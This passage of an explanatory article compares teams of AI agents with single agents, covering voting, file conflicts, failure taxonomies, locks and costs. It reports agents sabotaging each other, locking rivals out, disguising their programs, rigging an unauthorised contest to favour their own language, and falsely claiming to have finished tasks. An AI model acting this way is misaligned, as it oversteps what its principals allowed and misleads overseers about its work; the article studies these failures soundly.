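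The last remedy is to give more weight to agents with a better record. If agents err independently, the ideal weight for one that is right with probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). An agent that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so one 90% agent outvotes two 70% agents but not three. The harness should apply these weights when it counts the votes and not announce them to the agents, because agents tend to follow a labelled peer whether or not it is right. When Soffer and colleagues described peers that gave wrong answers as "safety-aligned", conformity rose from 13.3% to 19.6%. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers in divided groups, and 20.6% when one member had a title such as "team leader".

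Weighting agents by their accuracy also requires enough past cases with known answers to tell an agent that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 70%. Those cases have to resemble the current one. Otherwise, an agent that earned its record on database faults could have the most influence when the bank is at fault.

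## Conflicting, duplicated and stalled work

A swarm that has found the cause of a failure still has to fix it, and its agents can get in each other's way while they do. They edit the same files, use the same machines and spend from the same budget. In the payment case, any of these clashes could happen within minutes:

- **Duplicated work.** Two agents find the connection leak and each spend eight minutes writing a fix. The company pays for both and can use only one.
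- **Undone work.** One agent raises the database's limit on open connections to keep payments going. Another compares the settings with last week's, takes the new limit for a mistake and restores the old one.
- **Deadlock.** One agent has reserved the payment service and is waiting for the database. Another has reserved the database and is waiting for the payment service. Neither gives up its reservation, so both wait forever.
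- **A rush.** Twenty agents query the database at once to see whether it has recovered. Their queries take up the last free connections, and more payments fail.

Clashes over files are likely even when agents choose their files independently. Cho and Lee (2026), in *AgentRoom*, give the chance that at least two of *N* agents pick the same one of *K* files:

1 − (1 − 1/*K*)(1 − 2/*K*) … (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*).

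If each agent independently picks a file at random, the chance that at least two pick the same one is 20% for two agents and five files, and 42% for five agents and twenty files. The real rate should be higher for copies of one model, because they tend to make the same choices.

Agents already work side by side in many public software projects. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a count of 33,596 changes proposed by coding agents, 79% of which were open at the same time as another agent's proposal. In the study's merge tests, 20% of 601 pairs of proposals from the same coding product changed the same text in conflicting ways, compared with 42% of 115 pairs from different products. When the comparison was limited to the same projects, the gap was smaller and could be due to chance.

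### A taxonomy of failed runs

The best-known classification of what goes wrong in teams of agents is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They built its categories from traces, which are full records of what the agents wrote and did. To check the labels, three annotators independently labelled 15 traces. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then labelled traces on a larger scale.

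The taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the shares in the table, which come from an early version with just over 200 traces.

| Category | Share | Examples | In the payment case |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 41.8% | Repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop | The log agent searches the same hour of logs again and again |
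| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | Not asking for clarification; ignoring another agent's input | The agent writing the fix ignores a report that the old servers are failing too |
| Verification | 21.3% | Stopping too early; wrongly confirming a result | The swarm declares the failure over while payments still time out |

One run can contain several failures, so the shares show how common each category of failure is, not how many runs it caused to fail. The shares also depend on which systems the researchers studied.

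Cemri and colleagues have since expanded the collection to more than 1,600 traces. In December 2025, with researchers from IBM, they applied the taxonomy to agents that handle IT incidents, a task similar to the payment failure. Runs with Gemini 3 Flash showed 2.6 failure modes on average and runs with GPT-OSS-120B showed 5.3, as one early mistake led to others. The researchers also began to separate fatal failures from harmless ones, since an agent that repeats a step may still succeed. Wrongly confirming success was nearly universal. The researchers therefore recommend that ordinary code, not the model, use evidence such as a cleared alert to decide when an incident is over.

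Other researchers have narrowed or extended MAST. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes one classification that covers only handoffs and another that uses deliberately planted errors, so the correct label is known from the start. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents with separate principals and private information. Some of the failure modes it describes have no counterpart in MAST, such as an agent never finding out that another agent has the ability it needs.

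None of MAST's 14 failure modes specifically covers two agents changing the same file or competing for the same machine. Controlled experiments are a better guide to those conflicts.

### Two coding agents compared with one

Most of these experiments use programming tasks, where tests can check the result. Programmers usually keep shared code in Git, a program that records every change. Each agent edits its own branch and then opens a pull request, which asks to merge the branch into the main version. Git combines changes to different lines automatically and reports a merge conflict when two branches change the same lines.

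*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents that each had to add one feature to the same software library. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other. Both features had to pass their tests after the copies were merged. Over 652 tasks, pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features.

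On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Part of this drop is probably because each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If features succeed independently and the chance that two both work is 68.6%, the chance should be 57% for three and 47% for four. The measured rates are well below that, so coordination seems to get harder as the team grows.

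Messages reduced merge conflicts but did not raise the success rate. Pairs that sent a plan in their first turn had conflicts 29% of the time, compared with 52% for other pairs. But agents can agree on who edits which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed the values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues also reviewed 50 failures by hand. In 42% of them, an agent carried on as if its partner's announced work did not exist. Another 32% involved broken promises, and 26% involved poor communication, such as unanswered questions.

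A newer experiment found the same problem with stronger models than those in that study, which are now more than a year old. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, imagine two programmers who each give a task to their own agent without knowing about the other's request. In some pairs of tasks, the obvious solutions change the same code in incompatible ways, though a joint solution exists. In others, the two pieces of code have to fit together, which fails if, for example, one agent writes a function that returns a list while the other expects a dictionary. The table gives the success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 and the cost of the incompatible tasks relative to a single agent.

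| Arrangement | Incompatible edits | Pieces that must fit | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| One agent after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
| Two turns each, alternating | 50% | 80% | 1.88 |
| Both at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Both at once, each aware of the other | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
| Both at once, with messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
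| Both at once, with messages and each other's task | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |

Six other combinations of model and harness showed the same pattern. Their average success rate fell from 60% to 19% on tasks with incompatible edits and from 72% to 53% on tasks whose pieces had to fit together. The scoring favored the parallel agents, because a run counted as a success if any of three merging methods produced working code. But Mediratta and colleagues chose tasks that require coordination, so the results show how well agents handle conflicts and don't measure how often conflicts occur.

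Most agents could do their own part. In 58% of the failures where agents made incompatible edits in parallel, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no combination of their code passed both sets of tests. Where the pieces had to fit together, in 53% of failures the code merged without conflict and then broke because names or data formats didn't match.

The messages were mostly about the right things but had little effect because agents read them too late. Agents never read about a third of them, and read only 21% to 23% before starting to edit. Some pairs agreed on a sound design, but then each agent left the merging to the other.

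When each agent also had the other's task, the agents named one of themselves as the owner of the disputed code in 85% of their conversations about incompatible edits. Runs with a named owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one. The agents chose whether to name an owner, so some of that gap may arise because they did so more often on easier tasks. Still, Mediratta and colleagues found that merge conflicts fell from 67% to 18% of runs when the agents had each other's tasks, which suggests that settling ownership early helps.

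When agents work in turn, they avoid most of these problems, but the second agent can overwrite the first one's work. When this happened, the first agent's task passed its tests in 37% of runs, compared with 73% otherwise. Showing agents the history of earlier edits raised the share of handoffs with overwriting from 15% to 30%, because agents often mistook their partner's edits for failed attempts at their own task. In KC and Budathoki's software repairs, a record of earlier work helped the second agent, but both agents had the same task. When agents have different tasks, the handoff also has to include the purpose of each change.

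### Larger swarms and shared queues

In August 2026, Anthropic tested coordination on a larger scale by having swarms of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository. Each swarm ran for 12 hours on one of five models.

With the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of pull requests that were merged fell steeply as the swarm grew. Their swarms of 80 agents opened 876 and 980 pull requests, most of which were never merged. Agents often abandoned changes that conflicted with other agents' work. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high merge rate when several agents wrote files together.

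Anthropic also varied the instructions. Some swarms were free to form their own teams, some had prescribed teams such as programming and play testing, and some had one agent as chief executive. The different instructions made little difference. All the games were poor, with confusing interfaces and a pace too fast or slow for human players. A high merge rate therefore indicates that agents avoided blocking each other, but it doesn't measure the quality of what they made. Keeping to separate files is a reasonable way to avoid conflicts, but only when the task divides neatly.

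In a second experiment, Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon began checking for a free place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests.

Each agent has a reason to ask repeatedly, since the one that asks most often is most likely to get the next free place. When all of them do it, none of them gains an advantage and the system uses its capacity to refuse requests. Anthropic gives figures for only one run and doesn't report how many jobs the system could have accepted, so it's unclear how much capacity was lost. But the mechanism is familiar from ordinary software, and could easily make a slow payment database fail completely.

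### Three agents with incompatible assignments

Better timing doesn't help when agents have conflicting orders. In the payment case, one team might tell its agent to restore the old version while another tells its agent to keep the new one running. Each agent would find its version replaced and put it back. Reid and colleagues warned in their 2025 report that agents with individually sensible goals can produce a bad overall result even within one organisation.

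Anthropic's third experiment created such a conflict. A program ran on a shared machine, and three copies of a model each had to rewrite it in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

With every model, the agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They locked each other out of the machine, kept shutting down each other's programs and disguised their own. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups: force, where one agent locked the others out; passivity, where all but one gave up; truce, where all agreed on a way to stop; and not settled.

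Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were unresolved after four hours. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. In many of the successful runs, the agents apologised, removed their hostile code and asked a human to step in.

The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some Mythos runs, one agent locked out the others, then reversed this before a truce. A more capable agent can do more damage before it starts to cooperate. A truce may also fail to give the principals what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents ended the fighting by holding a contest to see which version ran fastest, though no user had agreed to let a contest decide the language. The agent with the Rust version looked for measures that seemed neutral but favoured Rust, and the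 losers then gave up their assignments.

### File ownership and separate copies

The simplest way to prevent two agents from changing the same file is to give each file one owner. In *AgentRoom*, an agent claims a file before writing to it, and the system refuses the claim if another agent holds the file. Cho and Lee tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a program for financial accounts, and a language model scored the results from 0 to 1. A single agent averaged 0.54. Two agents that worked separately averaged 0.46, because combining their folders let one agent's file replace the other's file of the same name. Two agents that shared a folder, claimed files and exchanged messages averaged 0.67.

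The pair had as much time as the single agent but about twice the computing power, and the test doesn't show how much the claims alone contributed. Cho and Lee also found that quality declined with more than two agents. Their shared folder merges simultaneous edits without losing any text, but it cannot check whether the text makes sense. If two agents insert incompatible versions of a function, both versions stay and the program breaks.

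Ownership slows changes that span files with different owners. If the fix for the payment service requires edits to both the payment code and the database settings, one owner has to wait for the other. The orchestrator can avoid some of this waiting by giving closely linked files to one agent, but less of the work can then be done in parallel.

Separate working copies let agents edit the same file without disturbing each other until their changes are merged. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) combines these copies with a manager that maps how parts of the work depend on each other, assigns the parts that are ready and merges the results. Agents must test their work before submitting it and may not change certain shared files. The table compares a single agent with teams of one manager and two to four workers.

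| Task and model | Score, one agent | Score, team | Team's time | Team's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing research papers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 | 63.3 | 1.2 times | 2.0 times |
| Reproducing research papers, MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 1.2 times | 2.4 times |
| Writing Python libraries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 59.1 | 2.3 times | 4.3 times |
| Writing Python libraries, MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3 | 57.0 | 2.5 times | 2.8 times |

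In these tests, teams of separate copies scored higher than a single agent but took longer, even though the copies worked in parallel. A third model, GLM 4.7, showed the same pattern. The teams could also take more steps in total, but doubling the single agent's limit from 100 to 200 steps helped it little.

Copies also can't prevent every clash in an incident. An agent can test a fix on a copy of the payment service, but the single live service can use only one version of a setting at a time.

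### Locks and records of finished work

A lock reserves a task or resource for one agent until the agent releases it. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how locks failed at Cursor. Agents claimed tasks in a shared file, but they held locks too long, forgot to release them or changed the file without a lock. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three.

Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a write if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but a rejected agent has to read the file again and redo its update. Agents with equal status still avoided hard tasks. Cursor eventually separated planners, which create tasks, from workers, which carry them out.

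Locks that expire prevent a crashed agent from blocking the others forever. If the lock on a payment test expires after five minutes and the test takes eight, a second agent will start the same test, but if the lock lasts an hour, a crash could hold up the investigation for that long. Engineers can prevent deadlock by requiring every agent to reserve resources in the same order, such as the payment service before the database, though agents then sometimes hold a resource before they need it.

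A lock doesn't stop an agent from repeating work that another has already finished. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, shows this in a simulation with 32 simple scripted agents:

| Coordination | Completed work that was a duplicate | Different tasks finished per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 2.3 |
| Locks | 64% | 3.8 |
| Locks and a shared record of finished tasks | 0% | 8.0 |

The zero result follows almost directly from the simulation's rules, because the scripted agents always check the record and skip finished tasks. Language models may be less consistent. But the simulation shows why locks need to be paired with a record of finished tasks. The shared database in Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem provided both.

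Having agents claim tasks doesn't prevent duplicated work if the work has not been divided into separate problems. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that claimed tasks by creating lock files. This worked while there were many separate failing tests. When the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then compiled most of the kernel with an established compiler and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler, so that each agent encountered different bugs. This required a new test system and a compiler that was already known to work.

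### Merging, limits and human decisions

A separate agent can merge the work of several others, but Cursor found that it can become a bottleneck. Lin reports that Cursor dropped the role because workers could resolve conflicts themselves. Geng and Neubig make the agent whose submission caused a conflict responsible for resolving it, so it is clear which agent must act.

Merging also happens too late to fix a bad division of work. In Mediratta and colleagues' experiment, when edits were incompatible, the six other set-ups had a success rate of 9% with Git alone and 19% with a model trained to resolve conflicts. Having one agent start from the other's finished work raised the rate to 60%, using about as many tokens but taking longer.

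The harness can limit how often each agent sends requests to a shared queue or database, and make it wait longer after each refusal. An agent that waits one second after its first refusal and doubles the wait each time sends 12 requests in an hour, instead of the 108,000 it would send at 30 a second. By then the wait has grown to 34 minutes, so the agent may still be waiting long after the database has recovered. Engineers usually cap the wait to prevent this, and vary it randomly so that identical agents don't all retry at once. Limits on token use have a similar drawback, since a fixed share for each agent can leave an urgent job short of tokens while another agent's share goes unused.

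None of these measures can settle which of two conflicting orders agents should follow. That decision belongs to the principals, and agents may not recognise when to ask them. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues spent two weeks in February 2026 testing agents that had email accounts and control of their own machines. They judged that the agents could carry out subtasks but could not reliably tell when to hand over to their owner. One agent kept answering the same emails because its instructions didn't say when to stop, and several reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

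Having the harness trigger the referral is therefore safer. In the payment case, it could suspend both agents' permission to change the live service as soon as one reverses the other's change, and alert the manager. Restricting that permission to a single agent from the start would prevent the conflict, but every change would then have to go through that agent. Referral takes up the manager's time and leaves the dispute open until the manager replies, so it needs a fallback agreed in advance, such as the backup processor.

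## When a team of agents does better than one

A team of agents needs locks, merges and referral rules that a single agent doesn't. The extra work is justified only if the team solves more tasks, finishes sooner or covers more material. A fair test compares the team with one agent that has the same tools and budget, but many experiments on teams leave out this comparison.

### One budget, shared or kept whole

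Kim and colleagues made the largest comparison of this kind, with 260 configurations. Each configuration combined one of six tests, one of nine models and one of five structures (a single agent, or an independent, centralised, decentralised or hybrid team). The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old. Prompts and tools stayed the same throughout, and the members of a team shared the same fixed amount of computation that a single agent had to itself.

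The second column of the table gives the share of tasks that a single agent solved, averaged over the models. The other columns give the relative change with a team, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Test | One agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
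| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | – |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |

Averaged over every team and test, the change was −0.3%. Teams did much better than single agents at financial analysis and much worse in Minecraft. Elsewhere the differences were fairly small, apart from some clear losses. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks each for software repairs and command-line work, so differences of a few per cent on those two tests mean little.

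The records of individual runs show why the extremes are so far apart. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the item in three turns. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third. Splitting off the first two jobs was pointless, because the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. In financial analysis, a single agent ran out of turns before it had examined any source in depth. A team could send one agent to the news, another to the company's official filings and a third to its operations, which gave the orchestrator findings to combine.

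The budget was very small, averaging 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt. Three agents would have had 1,600 each, and a few messages could use up much of that. The results are good evidence about splitting a small budget, but weaker evidence about agents that can each spend millions of tokens.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts a configuration's success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. According to the formula, extra agents help when a single agent does badly and start to hurt once it solves about 45% of the tasks. The proposed reason is that a good single agent leaves fewer mistakes for a team to correct, while the team still has to coordinate as much as before.

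On software repairs and command-line tasks, the rule was right for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test. The results in the table fit the rule less well, because decentralised teams gained on office tasks, where a single agent solved 62.9%, while teams gained little or nothing on command-line tasks, where it solved 34.4%. A team seems to have more room to help when a single agent scores low, but the task also has to divide well.

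The exact figure of 45% deserves little weight. It comes from dividing one coefficient of the formula by another, and the first could easily be zero. The 260 configurations also come from only six tests, and once Kim and colleagues corrected for this, the link between the single agent's score and the benefit of extra agents was no longer statistically significant. They still call the threshold their most robust finding, but the main coefficient that remained significant shows only that tasks which are easy for one agent are also easy for teams. A second significant coefficient gives the threshold some support, since it suggests that error-prone structures are at a greater disadvantage where a single agent is strong.

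Their claim that teams suffer most on tasks with many tools is weaker still. Taken literally, the coefficient behind it has the wrong sign. It lowers the predicted score of efficient structures as tools are added, and the single agent is the most efficient structure. The office tasks involved the most tools, 16, and were one of the tests where a team did better than a single agent.

The formula explains about 37% of the variation in success among configurations left out of the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A version with only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents explains 36%, so the measures of coordination add almost nothing to the prediction.

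The formula is better at choosing a structure than at predicting a score. It picked the best structure for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a version that used only the model's ability. But those configurations came from the same six tests as the rest, and Kim and colleagues report that success rates on an entirely new type of task are hard to predict. A company that wants to know whether a team would diagnose its payment failures better than one agent should try both on some old failures.

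### What "17 times the errors" means

The study reports error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised, with a single agent set at 1. These factors cannot be ratios of failure rates. Single agents failed 53.4% of the time on average, so even a team that failed every task would have a failure rate only 1.9 times as high.

Kim and colleagues define the factor as the extra computation caused by coordination failures, and they estimate it by analysing the tokens in each run's records. They also give a separate ratio for tasks, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which they put at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply ratios of 1.18 for independent teams, which failed 63.0% of the time, and 1.01 for centralised teams, which failed 53.7%.

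A simple bound supports the same conclusion. Suppose each of *n* agents makes a mistake with probability *p*, and any one mistake ruins the result. The team then fails with probability at most *np*, whether or not the mistakes are independent. If a single agent also fails with probability *p*, the team fails at most *n* times as often. The formula covers teams of up to four agents, so under these assumptions a team would fail at most four times as often as a single agent, well below a factor of 17.2.

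*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) derives a theorem about error amplification based on which agents can observe which others. Banu checks its predictions against published results only qualitatively, so agreement can support the idea that structures differ in how far errors spread, but it can't confirm the size of any amplification factor.

There are other reasons not to choose a team based on these factors. When Kim and colleagues added error amplification to their formula with the other measures, it had no significant effect of its own on success. Oddly, independent teams also have the highest factor for work caused by failed coordination, even though they don't coordinate and the study counted no coordination failures among them.

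That count of errors by type is probably more useful to an engineer. Single agents left out something they needed from earlier in the task in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases. Centralised teams did so in 8.3%, apparently because the orchestrator detected the gap when it combined the reports. Hybrid teams had the most coordination failures, at 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams.

### More agents or more tokens

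Companies rarely hold the budget fixed when they add agents. Epoch AI reports that the team of agents in Anthropic's research product beat a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on the company's own research test, but it also used 3.75 times as many tokens. A single agent that could make good use of the same number of tokens might have closed much of the gap.

Anthropic concluded that teams of agents work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". In its analysis of results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance.

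Models should need this help less as they get better at long tasks. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 gained 2.8% on BrowseComp when it could create subagents, compared with its best runs alone. That is far below 90.2%, but the two figures come from different tests, so the difference doesn't measure a decline.

Teams also tend to achieve less per token. In Kim and colleagues' study, a single agent had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as a centralised or decentralised team, and five times as many as a hybrid one. The success rates of these structures were nearly equal, so this is hard to reconcile with their statement that every structure had the same token budget. Presumably the budget covered the agents' reasoning but not all their messages to each other. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) estimates that teams typically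 use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent for an equivalent task, because they duplicate context, exchange messages and summarise results for handoffs.

### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

When a task has no natural end, the useful measure is how much each additional token adds to the results. In August 2026, Anthropic compared two ways of searching 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. In the first, agents worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code. In the second, 45 agents with identical instructions could look anywhere. Each had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new.

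| Claude Mythos Preview | Flaws found | Tokens | Tokens per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | 310,000 |
| Coordinating swarm | 266 | 27 million | 102,000 |

The swarm found about three times as many flaws per token overall, but about half of its finds were outside the core directories, the only places the independent agents had been told to look. Anthropic judges that the two approaches used a comparable number of tokens per flaw within the core code. If the swarm found about 133 flaws there and all of its tokens are counted towards them, it used around 200,000 tokens per flaw. The independent agents used 310,000, but they found only 21 flaws, so the difference could be due to chance.

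The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of communicating from the benefit of choosing where to look. Anthropic would have needed a third group of agents that could search anywhere but not communicate. The agents in the swarm did build their own tools and specialise in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects such specialisation to outperform uncoordinated search in the future. The choice of model also made a large difference, as a swarm running on Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

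Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the swarm missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found. The overlap also allows a rough estimate of the total number of flaws. If the swarm found the same share of all flaws in the core code as it did of those 21, about 57%, its 133 finds there imply a total of about 230. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The estimate is probably too low, because both searches would tend to find the easy flaws. Even by this estimate, the two methods together left many flaws undiscovered, and a company with money for more searching would do well to use both.

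Finding flaws suits a team unusually well because an agent that misses one doesn't spoil another agent's work. The swarm kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate. In the same experiments, swarms that had to build one game together did much worse.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The most impressive result so far from a large swarm is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how they worked together:

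1. OpenAI divided the agents into groups. Agents could send messages within their own group, and could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.
2. Different groups got different versions of the problem. Some tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down.
3. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem, about fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution to start from.
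4. OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches. After a while it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.
5. A group of roughly 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing and checking a version in Lean.

OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compared the fourth step to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026).

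The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while they worked on Navier–Stokes. On average, each of the 10,000 agents sent about 270 messages, or three an hour, and wrote around 48,000 tokens per message. There are 50 million possible pairs of agents, so most pairs cannot have exchanged a message. The agents spent nearly all of their effort on mathematics rather than coordination.

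The project avoided the ceiling that Kim and colleagues describe, where each agent's share of the budget becomes too small beyond three or four agents, because its budget grew with the team, to an average of 13 million tokens per agent. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026), in a post with the same title as OpenAI's, calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

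Making many attempts also helps more when a computer can check each proof than when the groups vote on an answer. If 20 groups work independently and each has a 10% chance of success, at least one succeeds 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). The computer can then identify a correct proof even if only one group found it, whereas the right answer would usually lose a vote among those groups.

OpenAI has not reported how a single agent using the same model would have done on the problem, so the project shows that a very large swarm can work, but not that it was necessary. The model was a large advance on GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI replaced it with a further trained version during the run. People also did part of the orchestrator's job by choosing the versions of the problem, noticing that the result on viscosity made Navier–Stokes promising, and moving the agents. In Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last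 Theorem, by contrast, one of the 1,000 agents was in charge, but it started from a known proof and a list of milestones.

### One agent and one prompt

A month later, OpenAI published 372 results that solve open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science or make substantial progress on them. A single agent produced almost all of these from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The results include a solution to the four-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computation as ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chat service, uses in three hours of thinking.

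A single agent can do original research without subagents, debate or an orchestrator, but this doesn't show that a single agent could have solved Navier–Stokes. A list of published single-agent results includes only problems that one agent solved, so any that needed a swarm would be missing. A fair test would give one agent and a team the same problems and the same number of tokens.

The two projects suggest a sensible order of work for a company with hundreds of separate problems. It can first give each problem to its own agent, which is fast because the agents work in parallel and don't need to coordinate. It can then use the swarm only on the unsolved problems that are worth the cost.

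### Removing subagents

Anthropic now gives similar advice to companies that build agents for everyday business. *Building multi-agent systems* states that single agents handle most business workflows well. It describes teams that spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems and then found that better instructions for one agent worked equally well. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with the simplest arrangement that could work and watching where it performs poorly.

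At a 2026 workshop, Anthropic showed how to simplify an agent that had grown too complicated. The example was Stock Pilot, an invented assistant that manages a shop's inventory. It had about 400 lines of instructions, 12 tools and three subagents, which forecast demand, wrote reports and helped with orders. According to a written summary on jc-aiwiki, an engineer kept only the forecasting subagent, and the share of tests the system passed rose from 62% to 92%, at lower cost.

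The improvement can't all be credited to removing the subagents, because the engineer also cut the instructions to 15 lines, moved the business rules into files that the agent opens when it needs them, and replaced the 12 tools with three general ones. One of the original failures was a handoff problem, in which a subagent did its job correctly but the orchestrator couldn't interpret the answer. Another came from two contradictory rules in the long instructions and had nothing to do with subagents. The test set also contained only a dozen tasks, and the engineer used the same tasks to improve the system and to measure it.

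The engineer's reasons for keeping a subagent are more useful than the score. They apply when many agents can work on a problem at the same time, as in a large search, or when a task needs a fresh context. An agent that has just written code, for example, is poorly suited to review it. The engineer kept the forecaster because a conversation with a customer might distort its forecast. The order helper and the report writer met neither condition, since they worked in sequence and benefited from knowing what the main agent knew.

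This is compatible with Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, which recommends subagents for side tasks that would clutter the main agent's context, such as tracing how an existing program handles logins. These subagents are temporary, while the ones Anthropic recommends removing are permanent roles, often copied from the job titles in a human team. A stronger model can take over more of these roles because it can keep track of more information and rules at once, but it still can't read three long files at the same time.

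### Choosing for the payment failure

With the times used earlier, the investigation of the payment failure takes 32 minutes one step at a time, or 21 minutes if agents read the evidence in parallel. The other figures needed to compare the arrangements are invented, but a company could replace them with its own:

- Every minute of failed payments costs €100.
- A wrong decision means another 30 minutes of failures, or €3,000.
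- Tokens cost €10 per million, and one agent needs a million for the whole investigation.
- One agent decides wrongly 30% of the time.

The chain has four agents, and each of its three handoffs takes a minute. Parallel division uses 3.75 times as many tokens as one agent, as Anthropic's research product did, and takes an extra minute to combine the reports. In the vote, five agents each carry out the full investigation, and counting the votes takes an extra minute. The agents' mistakes partly coincide, so the majority is wrong 25% of the time, as in the earlier example with a shared draw.

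| Arrangement | Minutes | Cost of tokens | Chance of a wrong decision | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 32 | €10 | 30% | €4,110 |
| Chain of four | 35 | €15 | 30% | €4,415 |
| Parallel division | 22 | €38 | 30% | €3,138 |
| Vote of five | 33 | €50 | 25% | €4,100 |

Parallel division is the cheapest by almost €1,000, entirely because it finishes sooner. Kim and colleagues' main measure is the share of tasks solved, which doesn't account for speed. A single agent that is right 70% of the time is well above their threshold, so following their formula would mean not using a team here. That would be the wrong choice for this company unless the team were wrong more than 62% of the time.

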